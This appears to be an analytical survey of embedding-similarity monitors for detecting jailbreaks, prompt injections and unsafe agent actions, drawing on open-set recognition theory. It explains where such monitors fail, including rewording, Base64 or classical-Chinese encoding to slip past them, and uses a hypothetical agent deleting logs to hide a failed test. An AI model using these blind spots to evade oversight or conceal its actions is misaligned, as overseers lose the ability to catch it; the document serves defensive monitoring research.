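# Can embedding-similarity monitors catch unsafe AI behavior they were never shown?

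## How a similarity monitor works and what counts as new behavior

An embedding-similarity monitor checks what enters or leaves an AI system by comparing it with stored examples. The item it checks may be a user's prompt, a language model's answer, or a step that an AI agent (a model that runs commands and operates software on someone's behalf) is about to take. A small separate model turns the item into a list of numbers. The monitor then measures how close that list is to the lists for known examples of misbehavior, and raises an alarm if it finds a close match. Much of the published work concerns two kinds of attack on language models, jailbreaks and prompt injections. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to act against its safety training, and prompt injections insert an attacker's instructions into text that the model reads.

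Long before language models existed, network defenders were comparing traffic with signatures, the recorded patterns of earlier attacks. In *Detecting Known and Novel Network Intrusions*, Bouzida and Cuppens treat it as common knowledge that this method detects only known attacks. A monitor that compares embeddings should do better because a match doesn't have to be exact, but how much better is uncertain. It might recognize kinds of misbehavior that are missing from its stored examples, or it might recognize only reworded versions of those examples. To tell which, we need to know what the monitor computes and what people mean by "new".

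### From a text to a score

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a model assigns to a text or action so that similar items get similar vectors. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) used a compact embedding model that produces 384 numbers per prompt to screen prompts; larger models produce 1,024 or 4,096. What counts as similar depends on how the model's developers trained it. Galinkin and Sablotny (2025), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, note that one training objective gives similar texts similar vectors, while another does the same for questions and their answers. Neither objective has much to do with safety. For content moderation, TikTok trained embedding models on 430 million videos, more than half of them with fine-grained labels, so that two videos that look alike but carry different risk labels get dissimilar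 vectors (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation*).

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Here $u \cdot v$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\|u\|$ is the length of $u$. Dividing by the lengths makes the result depend only on the vectors' directions. A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and -1 means they point in opposite directions. Many systems scale every vector to length 1 in advance, so each comparison takes only one multiplication per entry and a sum.

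To set up the monitor, its builder collects examples $r_1, \dots, r_N$, the reference library, and embeds each of them once. When a new item $x$ arrives, the monitor embeds it with the same model, written $e$, and looks up the closest reference:

$$s(x) = \max_{1 \le i \le N} \cos\big(e(x), e(r_i)\big)$$

This is the nearest-reference score. The monitor flags $x$ if $s(x) \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the threshold, and otherwise lets it through.

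Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) tested this rule in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*. They started with 15,237 unsafe English prompts, removed duplicates and malformed entries, and kept a prompt only if at least one of two other safety models also judged it unsafe. That left 13,811 reference prompts. To set the threshold, they tried a range of values on separate labeled prompts and chose the one that caught the most attacks while flagging at most 1% of harmless prompts. For a single threshold across queries in four languages, they used 0.66. This value does not carry over to another embedding model, because the same cosine similarity can indicate different degrees of likeness in different models.

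Because the rule takes a maximum, an item's score depends only on its nearest reference, and several partial matches don't add up to a higher score. Adding a reference can raise an item's score but never lower it, so at a fixed threshold a growing library can only flag more items, both harmful and harmless. When Alanova and colleagues went from using a quarter of their library to using all of it, at an evidently loose setting, the share of English attacks caught rose from 94.8% to 98.1%, and the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 63.2% to 80.1%.

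Some systems modify the maximum-similarity rule. Galinkin and Sablotny stored harmless prompts beside jailbreaks and classified each new prompt by either its nearest entry or its ten nearest. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, retrieves the 16 nearest of 40,000 labeled cases for each new post. A case counts as a vote for its label only if the post is close enough to meet that case's own threshold. A case whose risk lies in a subtle hint gets a stricter threshold than a blatant one.

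### Libraries of unsafe and of normal cases

A monitor with a known-unsafe library flags whatever is close to a stored example of misbehavior and passes whatever is far from all of them as safe. Harmless traffic passes this way, but so does a dangerous act unlike any stored example, and the monitor's output doesn't distinguish them. Classification theorists call the region far from every stored example "open space." Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, list two ways an attack can end up there. It may be new and lie in another region, or an attacker who knows about the monitor may reword a prompt until its similarity to known attacks drops.

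CaseLaw departs from the rule by sending a post to a human reviewer if no retrieved case reaches its threshold. Unmatched posts therefore don't pass unreviewed, but the reviewers' workload depends on the library's coverage. In a general-purpose assistant, where most harmless requests resemble no stored case, reviewers would get more requests than they could handle.

The reverse design uses a library of known-normal examples and flags whatever is far from them, so nobody has to foresee the misbehavior. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) model only safe data for this reason in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, arguing that a detector that never saw unsafe examples has no bias toward any particular category of harm. They work on a language model's internal states instead of text embeddings, but the logic is the same. However, unusual behavior isn't necessarily unsafe,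 and a harmless request on an odd subject can also be far enough from the library to be flagged.

A production system at the security company Sangfor shows how people live with that. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, score each conversation by its average cosine distance, one minus the cosine, to the ten nearest items in the data on which they trained their safety filter:

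$$s_{\text{new}}(x) = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{x' \in \text{NN}_{10}(x)} \big(1 - \cos(e(x), e(x'))\big)$$

The system keeps a conversation if it scores above the 99th percentile of the scores that the training items get against one another. The training data include both harmful and harmless items, so they represent known behavior, not just harmless behavior. A high score alone doesn't raise an alarm. The system groups the outliers and passes on only groups of at least 30 to security staff, who decide whether each group is a new harm, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise.

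A monitor that measures distance from normal behavior can also miss attacks that resemble normal behavior. Bouzida and Cuppens found that the anomaly detectors of their day, which flagged departures from ordinary network use, missed some new attacks too.

### Four degrees of novelty

Claims that a monitor catches attacks it was "never shown" are hard to compare because the phrase can mean very different things. For example, a monitor's library might hold only one jailbreak, a prompt that tells the model to play an AI without rules and then asks for a phishing email (a message that tricks people into giving up their passwords).

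A paraphrase changes the words of a prompt but keeps the trick and the request, so only the exact string is new to the monitor. A new variant of a known method differs more from known prompts. For example, the prompt might still rely on role-play but use a new story, in which the model plays a retired swindler in a novel who dictates the email to an apprentice.

With a new method for a known harm, the attacker drops the role-play and asks for the same phishing email in classical Chinese, or disguises the request with mathematical symbols. Ming and colleagues had to adapt Sangfor's filter to both techniques. Here, "never shown" means that the library has plenty of examples of the harm but none of the technique. With a new kind of harm, the library has no examples of the harm either. Ming and colleagues describe a bank where the filter let through requests for help with gambling. Such requests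 use no trick and read like any other customer's question, on a subject for which the filter had no examples.

A similarity score need not fall steadily from the paraphrase to the new harm, because people sort these cases by meaning and technique, while the monitor compares only the angles between embeddings. Ahmed and colleagues found that harmful prompts written in Base64, a standard way to rewrite text as a string of letters and digits, looked like harmless content in their embedding space. Decoding such a prompt gives back the original word for word, so similarity failed even on familiar harms, and they had to decode the prompts before embedding them.

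Published tests often group several of these degrees of novelty together. *OpenEvoShield* (2026) studies attacks on groups of cooperating AI agents and counts four types as novel: new trigger phrasings, undocumented side channels in software interfaces, flooding of a model's context window (the text it can take in at once), and attacks carried over from another task domain. Its detector is a trained system with a component for unfamiliar inputs, not a nearest-reference rule. It caught 61.8% of these attacks on average, but the rate varied by type. The rate was highest for flooding attacks, at 71.5%, and lowest for attacks from another domain, at 52.2%, because those overlapped with the agents' normal reasoning.

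The label "zero-shot" needs the same care. It usually means that a system does a task without examples of it. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares a prompt with a clean version of itself and flags the prompt if the cosine distance between their embeddings is large. The paper describes the method as needing no prior knowledge of attack types. But the researchers first fine-tuned the embedding models on pairs of clean and injected emails from the same five attack categories that appear in the test, so only the particular emails were new to the detector.

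How much this matters in practice depends on how novel real attacks are. A 1999 contest in network intrusion detection, whose data is in the UCI KDD Archive, had 24 types of attack in its training data and 14 more that appeared only in the test. According to its task description, some experts believe that most novel attacks are variants of known ones, so known signatures can be enough to catch them. If the same is true of AI misbehavior, a known-unsafe library could be very useful even if it fails on new kinds of harm. Ming and colleagues are less hopeful, because they think methods that retrieve stored attacks must first encounter each attack and then generalize weakly to its variants.

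### A worked example with invented scores

Suppose the library holds one case: an agent deleted a log file to hide that a test had failed. The monitor then checks three new actions. The first is the same act with different file names and commands. The second is harmless log cleanup to free disk space. In the third, the agent copies login credentials to an outside server. The scores below are invented for illustration.

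| New action | Score | Correct verdict | Threshold 0.40 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log deletion, reworded | 0.91 | flag | flag | flag | flag |
| Harmless log cleaning | 0.86 | pass | flag (wrong) | flag (wrong) | pass |
| Credentials copied out | 0.42 | flag | flag | pass (wrong) | pass (wrong) |

At a threshold of 0.80, the monitor catches the reworded deletion, wrongly flags the log cleaning and misses the theft. No threshold gets all three right, because the harmless log cleaning scores higher than the theft. The threshold must be 0.42 or lower to catch the theft, but above 0.86 to avoid flagging the log cleaning.

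The library's maintainer can add the credential theft as a second case and, using CaseLaw's approach, raise the threshold of the log-deletion case to 0.88. All three verdicts are then correct, but only because someone had already seen both mistakes. Switching to a library of known-normal behavior can make the monitor miss the original deletion. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so if the library includes the harmless cleaning as a normal case, the deletion scores 0.86 against it and looks like routine maintenance.

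METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, keeps a running collection called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It includes 25 cases that combine overreach with deception by the agent. In none of them did the agent effectively erase the evidence from its logs, so the example is a thought experiment in that sense too.

### Detection rate, false alarm rate and AUROC

The detection rate is the share of unsafe items that the monitor flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of acceptable items that it flags. In the example at 0.80 they are 50% and 100%. Each threshold gives one such pair, and a lower threshold can only raise both. AUROC, the area under the curve that these pairs trace out, sums up all thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that a random unsafe item scores as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, with ties counting half:

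$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{unsafe}} > s_{\text{ok}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s_{\text{unsafe}} = s_{\text{ok}})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The invented scores contain two pairs, each with an unsafe and an acceptable action. One pair is in the right order and one is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.5.

AUROC overstates how well a monitor works when its operators can tolerate few false alarms, because it gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use. Alanova and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.829 on English prompts from the same dataset as their library, but the same monitor caught only 25.6% of the attacks when false alarms were held to 1%. Even 1% is a high rate for a busy service, since a million harmless requests a day would produce 10,000 false alarms.

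The choice of acceptable items matters just as much. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) includes a test of ShieldGemma, a Google safety classifier. Against ordinary harmless instructions, its AUROC was 0.99, and it caught between 80% and 95% of harmful prompts at a 1% false alarm rate. Against harmless prompts chosen to be hard to tell from harmful ones, its AUROC fell to between 0.76 and 0.86 and its detection rate to between 15% and 31%. A similarity monitor also has trouble when acceptable items resemble harmful ones, and the log cleaning at 0.86 is a small example.

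### Why people use similarity monitors, and what the alternatives do differently

The main advantage of a similarity monitor is that an operator can change its behavior by editing its list of stored examples. At TikTok, moderators pick a few videos from a harmful new trend, and the system flags new uploads based on their highest cosine similarity to any of those videos. Liang and colleagues report that this deals with a new trend within one day, compared with an average of five days for retraining a classifier, and cuts the cost of handling trends by more than 80%. In CaseLaw, operators apply a policy change by relabeling old cases, without changing the models. Reviewers can also see why an alarm was raised by looking at the stored case that triggered it, and CaseLaw keeps a written rationale with each case.

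The other advantage of similarity monitors is speed. Ahmed and colleagues measured 37.6 milliseconds for their whole pipeline, against 255 for Llama Guard 2, Meta's language model for safety filtering. Their pipeline uses a trained classifier, but most of its time goes to computing the embedding, which a similarity monitor also has to do. A similarity monitor must then search its library, and Jaiswal and colleagues warn that this search slows down as the library grows.

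A trained classifier on embeddings starts from the same vectors and then learns, from labeled examples, how much weight each number deserves. In its simplest form, logistic regression, the probability of harm is

$$p(\text{harmful} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot e(x) + b)}}$$

with learned weights $w$ and a learned constant $b$ (the plain $e$ in the denominator is the base of natural logarithms). Such a classifier draws one boundary through the whole space. An item far from all the training data still falls on one side or the other, so it may set off an alarm where a known-unsafe library would stay silent. Whether the alarm is right is another matter. The border between the two designs is also blurry: one of the seven classifiers in Reflex-Guard simply lets the five nearest training examples vote.

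On familiar material, nearest-entry lookup can be about as accurate as a neural network. Using the same embeddings for both, Galinkin and Sablotny found that lookup missed 12.0% of jailbreaks and flagged 3.1% of harmless prompts, while a neural network missed 13.1% and flagged 2.4%. The test prompts came from the same sources as the stored ones, and the store also held harmless prompts, so the comparison doesn't measure performance on new attacks or with a library of only unsafe examples.

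By contrast, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, define an activation probe as a small model trained on the hidden states, or activations, of the model it monitors. The monitored model computes those activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no extra computation. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature* reports that separate safety models with 7 to 9 billion parameters take 50 to 90 milliseconds, detectors that read activations in a pass of their own take 16 to 26, and a probe that shares the monitored model's pass takes about 4. Customers who reach a model only through a company's interface cannot use a probe, because they cannot see the model's activations.

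A judge is a language model instructed to read an item and give a verdict. OpenAI had its model GPT-4o read a coding agent's reasoning, actions and final outputs to spot cheating on programming tasks. A judge can take context into account. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) receives the user's original request and up to 20 earlier steps along with each proposed action. The log example lacks this information. Deleting a log after a failed test and deleting one from a full disk may be the same command, and the difference is in what happened earlier. A similarity monitor could embed the earlier steps as well, but it would still base its decision on a single angle between embeddings.

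Judge models are slow, and their accuracy varies. Jaiswal and colleagues estimate that a second model's review can double the time per answer. It was still the best of the five defenses they tested, reducing successful jailbreaks to zero on two models, while vector matching left rates of roughly 25% to 30% on the larger models. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), a judge built on a small Gemini model caught 86.8% of attacks, compared with 73.6% for the better of two specialized safety models. But *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that a Llama model used as a judge caught 85.8% of openly harmful requests and only 7.1% of indirect injections, which are attacks hidden in documents and web pages.

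Some developers chain a detector with a language model judge because the detector uses less compute. Kramár and colleagues accept a probe's result when its score is very low or very high, and call a language model only for scores in between. The pair missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone, even though the language model ran on less than 10% of inputs. A known-unsafe similarity monitor is poorly suited to the probe's role because the chain accepts low scores without further review, and this monitor gives low scores to all items that resemble nothing in its library.

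## Theory: what a distance threshold can say about unfamiliar cases

A known-unsafe monitor passes anything that doesn't resemble an example in its library, which follows from the geometry of its distance rule. Computer vision researchers worked out this geometry while studying open-set recognition, the task of building image classifiers that can answer "none of these" when given an object from outside the training data. Their theorems also apply to similarity monitors, but a guarantee that makes an image classifier more reliable can make a monitor less reliable.

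### Known classes, unknown classes and open space

*Toward Open Set Recognition*, by Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), gave open-set recognition its first formal definition. An open-set test includes classes that the builder had no examples of, while a closed-set test uses only classes that appear in the training data. In the paper's running example, a classifier learns to recognize dogs, with frogs and birds as counterexamples, and then receives a picture of a raccoon.

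*Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of class, because builders can know something about a class without having examples of it. In a monitor, the stored types of misbehavior are "known known" classes, and labeled harmless examples are "known unknown" ones. An "unknown known" class has no examples but has a description, such as a line in a bank's policy against gambling advice. An "unknown unknown" class has neither. A judge model can use the policy line, but the nearest-reference rule uses only stored examples, so the description has no effect on the rule until someone writes a matching example.

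Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, give open space an exact definition. They draw a ball $B_r(x_i)$ of radius $r$ around each training example $x_i$ and count everything outside the balls:

$$\mathcal{O} = S_o - \bigcup_i B_r(x_i)$$

Here $S_o$ is one large ball that contains all the examples and the open space around them. Let $f(x)$ be 1 where the classifier recognizes the class and 0 elsewhere. The open space risk is then a ratio of two volumes:

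$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) = \frac{\int_{\mathcal{O}} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

If the ratio is 0.9, 90% of the region where the classifier outputs "dog" is far from any dog in the training data. Scheirer and colleagues justify using volume with the principle of indifference. Far from the data, there is no reason to prefer one label to another, so equal volumes of labeled space add equal risk.

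A classifier that recognizes only near-copies of its training examples reduces this risk to zero, but it isn't much use. The task is therefore formally defined as finding the function that minimizes $R_{\mathcal{O}} + \lambda R_{\mathcal{E}}$, where $R_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the error on the training data and $\lambda$ sets how much that error counts. *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) describes the task as a trade-off between the two.

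The builder chooses the radius $r$, and in many dimensions the open space risk is very sensitive to that choice. If a rule recognizes everything within $2r$ of a single example, the region it covers in $d$ dimensions has $2^d$ times the volume of the ball of radius $r$. The open space risk is therefore $1 - 2^{-d}$, which is 75% in two dimensions and 99.9% in ten. In an embedding space with hundreds of dimensions, a rule that reaches even modestly beyond $r$ has a risk of almost 1.

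### A bounded region, and why it works against a library of harms

If a score falls steadily as the distance to the nearest example grows, it exceeds a threshold exactly when that distance is below some value $\rho$, so the rule recognizes only items within $\rho$ of an example. With finitely many examples, the recognized region is bounded, and if $\rho$ is no larger than $r$, none of it lies in open space. Bendale and Boult prove more generally that if a classifier adds up such scores with nonnegative weights, or takes the highest of them, the builder can set a threshold that brings its open space risk below any desired level.

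The nearest-reference score is a maximum of this kind. For vectors of length 1, distance and cosine carry the same information:

$$\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)$$

A cosine of at least 0.8 therefore means a distance of at most $\sqrt{0.4}$, or about 0.63. Cosine ignores length, so if the vectors weren't scaled to length 1, the flagged region would be an unbounded cone. Scaled vectors all lie on a sphere, where any region is bounded, so the useful question is how much of the sphere the monitor flags.

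Many common classifiers lack this property. A neural network usually turns its class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials. Bendale and Boult point out that an item far from all the data can therefore still get a high probability. If it is so far from two classes that their exponentials are $e^{-50}$ and $e^{-55}$, the nearer class gets a probability of 99.3%. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) concludes that deep networks don't meet the formal definition of open-set recognition even if they reject items with a low softmax probability.

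The bounded region helps an image classifier, but whether it helps a monitor depends on what the library contains. Scheirer and colleagues tested their method on face verification, among other tasks. A door that opens only for faces close to a stored photograph of an employee keeps strangers out. If the same software stores photographs of people banned from the building instead, and refuses only faces close to those, it lets in everyone else, including a burglar whom nobody has photographed.

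A known-unsafe library works like the list of banned people. Its open space risk is the share of the flagged region that lies far from every stored harm. If that risk is zero, the monitor flags nothing far from the stored harms, so it misses every harm that lies there. A known-normal library works like the list of employees. With this kind of library, the bound does protect against unknown cases far from the stored examples, but it also causes false alarms on the harmless ones.

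Bendale and Boult warn that although a threshold with zero open space risk always exists, the classifier may generalize very little or not at all at that threshold. They also describe how a system could keep learning. It labels some items as unknown, people sort those into new classes, and the system adds the classes. A known-unsafe monitor never outputs "unknown", so its maintainers have no such items to sort and must get new entries from other sources, such as user complaints or a second detector.

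The bounded region contains vectors, though, and any number of different texts can have embeddings inside it. Two requests that people would classify as different harms may get nearly the same vector. Bendale and Boult show that their guarantee also holds in the original space when the transformation between the two spaces is linear, but the risk can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions the transformation drops. A neural encoder isn't linear, so the theorem doesn't limit the range of meanings that one ball can cover.

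### The reach of one reference

We can calculate how much a single reference covers if we assume that embeddings spread evenly over the sphere. Items within an angle $\theta$ of the reference form a cap, like the ice around a pole. The band of the sphere at angle $\varphi$ from the reference has a size proportional to $\sin^{d-2}\varphi$, so the cap's share of the sphere is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\int_0^{\theta} \sin^{d-2}\varphi \, d\varphi}{\int_0^{\pi} \sin^{d-2}\varphi \, d\varphi}$$

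For an angle of at most 90 degrees, substitute $\sin\varphi = \sin\theta \sin\psi$, with $\psi$ running from 0 to $\pi/2$. Then $\cos\varphi$ is at least as large as $\cos\psi$, which gives $d\varphi \le \sin\theta \, d\psi$. The numerator is therefore at most $\sin^{d-1}\theta$ times the integral of $\sin^{d-2}\psi$ from 0 to $\pi/2$, and that integral is half the denominator. So

$$\text{share} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\sin^{d-1}\theta$$

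A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to a sine of 0.6, so the bound becomes $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 0.6^{\,d-1}$. In three dimensions, the bound is 18% of the sphere, and the true share is 10%. In the 384 dimensions of Reflex-Guard's compact embedding model, the bound is about $5 \times 10^{-86}$. At that size, 13,811 references, as many as Alanova and colleagues stored, would together cover less than $10^{-81}$ of the sphere. An item unrelated to the library would practically never set off the alarm by chance, and adding more references would not change that.

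Real embeddings don't spread evenly, so these numbers illustrate the geometry and don't estimate any monitor's detection rate. Embeddings crowd into a narrow range of directions (anisotropy), which raises the cosine between unrelated texts. If they were spread evenly in 384 dimensions, a threshold of 0.3 would keep false alarms from a library of that size below one in 10,000. Alanova and colleagues used 0.66, though their target was looser, at most one false alarm in 100. Coverage also depends on the effective number of dimensions. If embeddings varied along only ten directions, each reference could cover up to 0.5% of the sphere, and the size of the library would start to affect the total covered.

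More important, new harms don't land at random points, because the encoder's developers trained it to place related texts together. A new kind of fraud may land near stored frauds even though the region within the threshold of each one covers a tiny share of the sphere. The calculation only rules out catching a new harm by luck, so if a monitor does catch one, the encoder must have placed it close to a stored example.

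### A learned boundary reaches further

In ordinary space, a linear classifier flags a half-space, meaning everything on one side of the plane $w \cdot e(x) + b = 0$, however far away. Scheirer and colleagues address this flaw in support vector machines, a standard method that places the plane as far as it can from the training examples on both sides. They add a second plane parallel to the first and count only items between the two as dogs. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) points out that the slab between the planes still takes up infinite space.

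On the unit sphere, flagging everything with a cosine of at least 0.8 to a single reference is also a linear rule, in which $w$ is the reference and $b$ is $-0.8$. A trained classifier gets its $w$ from many labeled examples, so $w$ need not point at any one of them. Its cutoff can also be close to zero, in which case it flags almost half the sphere.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose all harmful items share a direction $u$, and two unrelated topics have directions $t_1$ and $t_2$, with all three directions at right angles to one another. The library holds one harmful item, which is on the first topic and has the embedding $0.3u + 0.954t_1$. A harmless question on that topic has the embedding $t_1$, so its cosine with the stored item is 0.954. A new harmful item on the second topic, $0.3u + 0.954t_2$, has a cosine of only 0.09 with the stored item. The nearest-reference score is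 therefore higher for the harmless question than for the new harmful item, so any threshold that flags the harmful item also flags the question. A classifier with $w = u$ scores the new harmful item 0.3 and the harmless question 0, so a cutoff of 0.15 separates them correctly.

To find the direction $u$, the classifier needs harmless examples on the same topics as the harmful ones. Otherwise, it may learn to detect the topic rather than the harm. Harms also may not all share a direction. The classifier misses a new harm that has no component along $u$, and it flags a harmless item that happens to have one. Nothing corrects either mistake when the item is far from the training data.

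A classifier's confidence also doesn't reliably show when an input is unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested a language model that had been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and was 96% accurate at it. They then gave it a dataset that pairs questions with sentences. A confidence cutoff that accepted 95% of the familiar pairs also accepted more than 92% of the new ones.

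### The condition for catching new harms

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that without assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs matter, no detection method is guaranteed to do better than chance. This is because every useful detector leaves part of the input space unflagged, and some possible kind of input falls mostly in that part.

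For a known-unsafe library, the assumption it needs is that the encoder places new harms nearer to stored harms than harmless items are. If $x_{\text{new}}$ is a harm of an unstored kind and $x_{\text{ok}}$ is an acceptable item, the requirement is

$$s(x_{\text{new}}) > s(x_{\text{ok}})$$

The monitor's AUROC on that kind of harm measures how often a harmful action scores higher than a harmless one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the credential theft's low score in the earlier example would not have reduced it if every harmless action had scored even lower.

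A known weakness of open-set classifiers can help a monitor that compares behavior with known unsafe examples. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for the tendency to mistake a new class for a similar known one with high confidence. This is an error in an image classifier, but a monitor that mistakes a blackmail letter for a phishing email still raises an alarm, which is good enough in most systems. If the monitor instead compares behavior with known normal examples, the same tendency is harmful, because the monitor can mistake new unsafe behavior for normal behavior and miss it.

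The condition is easiest to meet for rewordings, and it is often plausible for new variants that keep the topic of a stored case. It is hardest to justify for a new kind of harm, which may share no topic with the library even though many harmless requests do. For example, a security team's question about how to recognize phishing shares most of its vocabulary with stored phishing attempts.

### Comparing two distances, or counting more neighbors

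If its library holds both unsafe and normal cases, a monitor can label some items "unknown". The nearest-neighbor ratio rule finds the unsafe case and the normal case closest to the item, then divides the smaller distance by the larger. If the ratio is below a cutoff, such as 0.80, the item takes the label of the nearer case. Otherwise, it is labeled unknown. An item unrelated to both cases is about equally far from each, so its ratio is near 1.

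The next table applies the rule to the three actions from the earlier example, after the maintainer has stored one harmless log cleaning as a normal case. The cosines are again invented, and the formula above converts them to distances.

| New action | Cosine to unsafe case | Cosine to normal case | Ratio of distances | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log deletion, reworded | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.75 | unsafe |
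| Harmless log cleaning | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.71 | normal |
| Credentials copied out | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.98 | unknown |

The ratio rule classifies the two log actions correctly and labels the theft unknown. But it would also label any harmless action unknown if its subject were missing from the library, so someone still has to review those cases. A single library entry can also change the result. If the library contained a routine backup to an outside server with a cosine of 0.70 to the theft, the ratio would drop to 0.72 and the rule would label the theft normal.

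*Open-Set Recognition with Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (2020) uses a variant with cluster centers instead of single examples, dividing the distance to the nearest center by the average distance to all the others. The paper argues that the space between centers is the most dangerous part of open space, and that plain distance does not penalize this region because it treats every direction around a center the same.

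The k-th-neighbor rule reduces the dependence on single entries in a different way. It is a method for out-of-distribution detection, the task of finding inputs from a different source than the training data, and it suits a known-normal library. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) scales all embeddings to length 1 and measures an item's distance to its k-th nearest known example. If k is 50, one stray entry in the library can't make an item look familiar. The threshold is set on known data alone, usually so that it accepts 95% of known items, which would give a monitor a 5% false alarm rate.

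At that setting, Sun and colleagues measured how often the rule accepted unfamiliar images as familiar. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the rate averaged 29% across five sets of unfamiliar images. It fell to 11% with a different training method, which pulls the embeddings of same-class images together. The rate still varied widely between sets. With the better network, the rule let through only 2% of house-number photographs but 39% of everyday objects from the related CIFAR-100 collection. With a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, it let through 16% of textures and 59% of photographs of places.

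Scaling the vectors reduced the average rate on ImageNet by about 61 percentage points, because familiar images have longer vectors and lie far from one another without scaling. The size of the library mattered much less, since a random 1% of the training images, with k reduced from 1,000 to 10, did almost as well as the full set. Averaging the distances to the k nearest neighbors, as Sangfor's system does with k = 10, worked about as well as using only the k-th distance.

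Sun and colleagues also prove that their rule makes the same decisions as an estimate of the best possible classifier, assuming unfamiliar items are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense region of known data. This assumption is the principle of indifference again. It may be reasonable for stray photographs, but it doesn't fit an attacker who words a request to look ordinary, or the bank customers' gambling questions, which read like normal traffic.

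### Familiar features and missing ones

Image classifiers can be good at detecting novel objects without representing what is novel about them. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, studied detectors that use a classifier's logits, the scores it computes for each class before turning them into probabilities. Each logit is a weighted sum of learned features, and the detector reports a novel object if even the highest logit is low. They hypothesize that this works because a novel object fails to activate the features of known classes.

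They found several signs of this. At one activation level, images of known classes activated about ten features on average and images of novel classes about six. Across 857 images of novel objects, virtually all the variation in scores came from features that normally signal a known object. They also blurred the main object in images of known classes, which removes familiar features without adding new ones. The detector's AUROC for telling known from novel then fell from 0.67 to 0.54.

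The hypothesis predicts that richer features should help, and they did. With ten known classes from CIFAR-100, the highest logit gave an AUROC of 0.757. After Dietterich and Guyer trained the network on 80 additional classes, the AUROC on the same ten known and ten novel classes rose to 0.886. The improvement didn't extend to a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an item is from the nearest class center after adjusting for how much the features vary. That detector reached only 0.588 with the richer network. Dietterich and Guyer think this is because a distance counts every feature, whereas each logit uses the features that matter for its class.

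Cosine similarity also counts every coordinate, so this result is a bad sign for similarity monitors. It is hard to say how bad, because Mahalanobis distance does worse than nearest neighbors on some tests. On ImageNet, using the same conventionally trained network for both methods, Sun and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance let through 87% of unfamiliar images, while the k-th-neighbor rule let through 55%.

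A monitor with a library of known-normal examples flags inputs that lack familiar features. If the library instead contains known-unsafe examples, a new harm that lacks their features gets a low score and passes.

Dietterich and Guyer also expect familiarity detectors to fail on a picture that shows a familiar object next to a novel one, since the familiar object activates all the usual features. An agent's work log could cause the same problem for a known-normal monitor. If the monitor computes one embedding for 50 routine steps and one theft, the routine steps may dominate the vector. For images, Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding each object first and scoring it separately. A monitor for agents could similarly embed each step separately, but that would make it harder to detect a harm made up of several innocent-looking steps.

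Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, find that detectors based on familiarity in a pretrained embedding space consistently miss anomalies made up of novel features, because the encoder doesn't capture those features well. They therefore search the image itself for parts that the familiar features don't explain. Combining this search with a familiarity score reduced missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult tests. A monitor that keeps only the embedding can't run this search, because it no longer has the information the encoder dropped.

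### Do embeddings contain the features that matter?

Li and colleagues tested this concern by training a small network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showing it dogs. The network learned to tell the three training classes apart with 95% accuracy, but its embeddings of dogs almost completely overlapped with those of cats. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The training task didn't require the features that distinguish a dog from a cat, so the network hadn't learned them.

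To find out how much of a detector's error comes from missing features, they built an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on correctly labeled embeddings of both familiar and unfamiliar images. No real detector would have those labels. They attribute the oracle's errors to information missing from the embeddings. In the main test, the oracle made errors on difficult datasets with all four ImageNet networks. It only approximates the best possible detector, because a curved boundary might separate images that a flat one can't.

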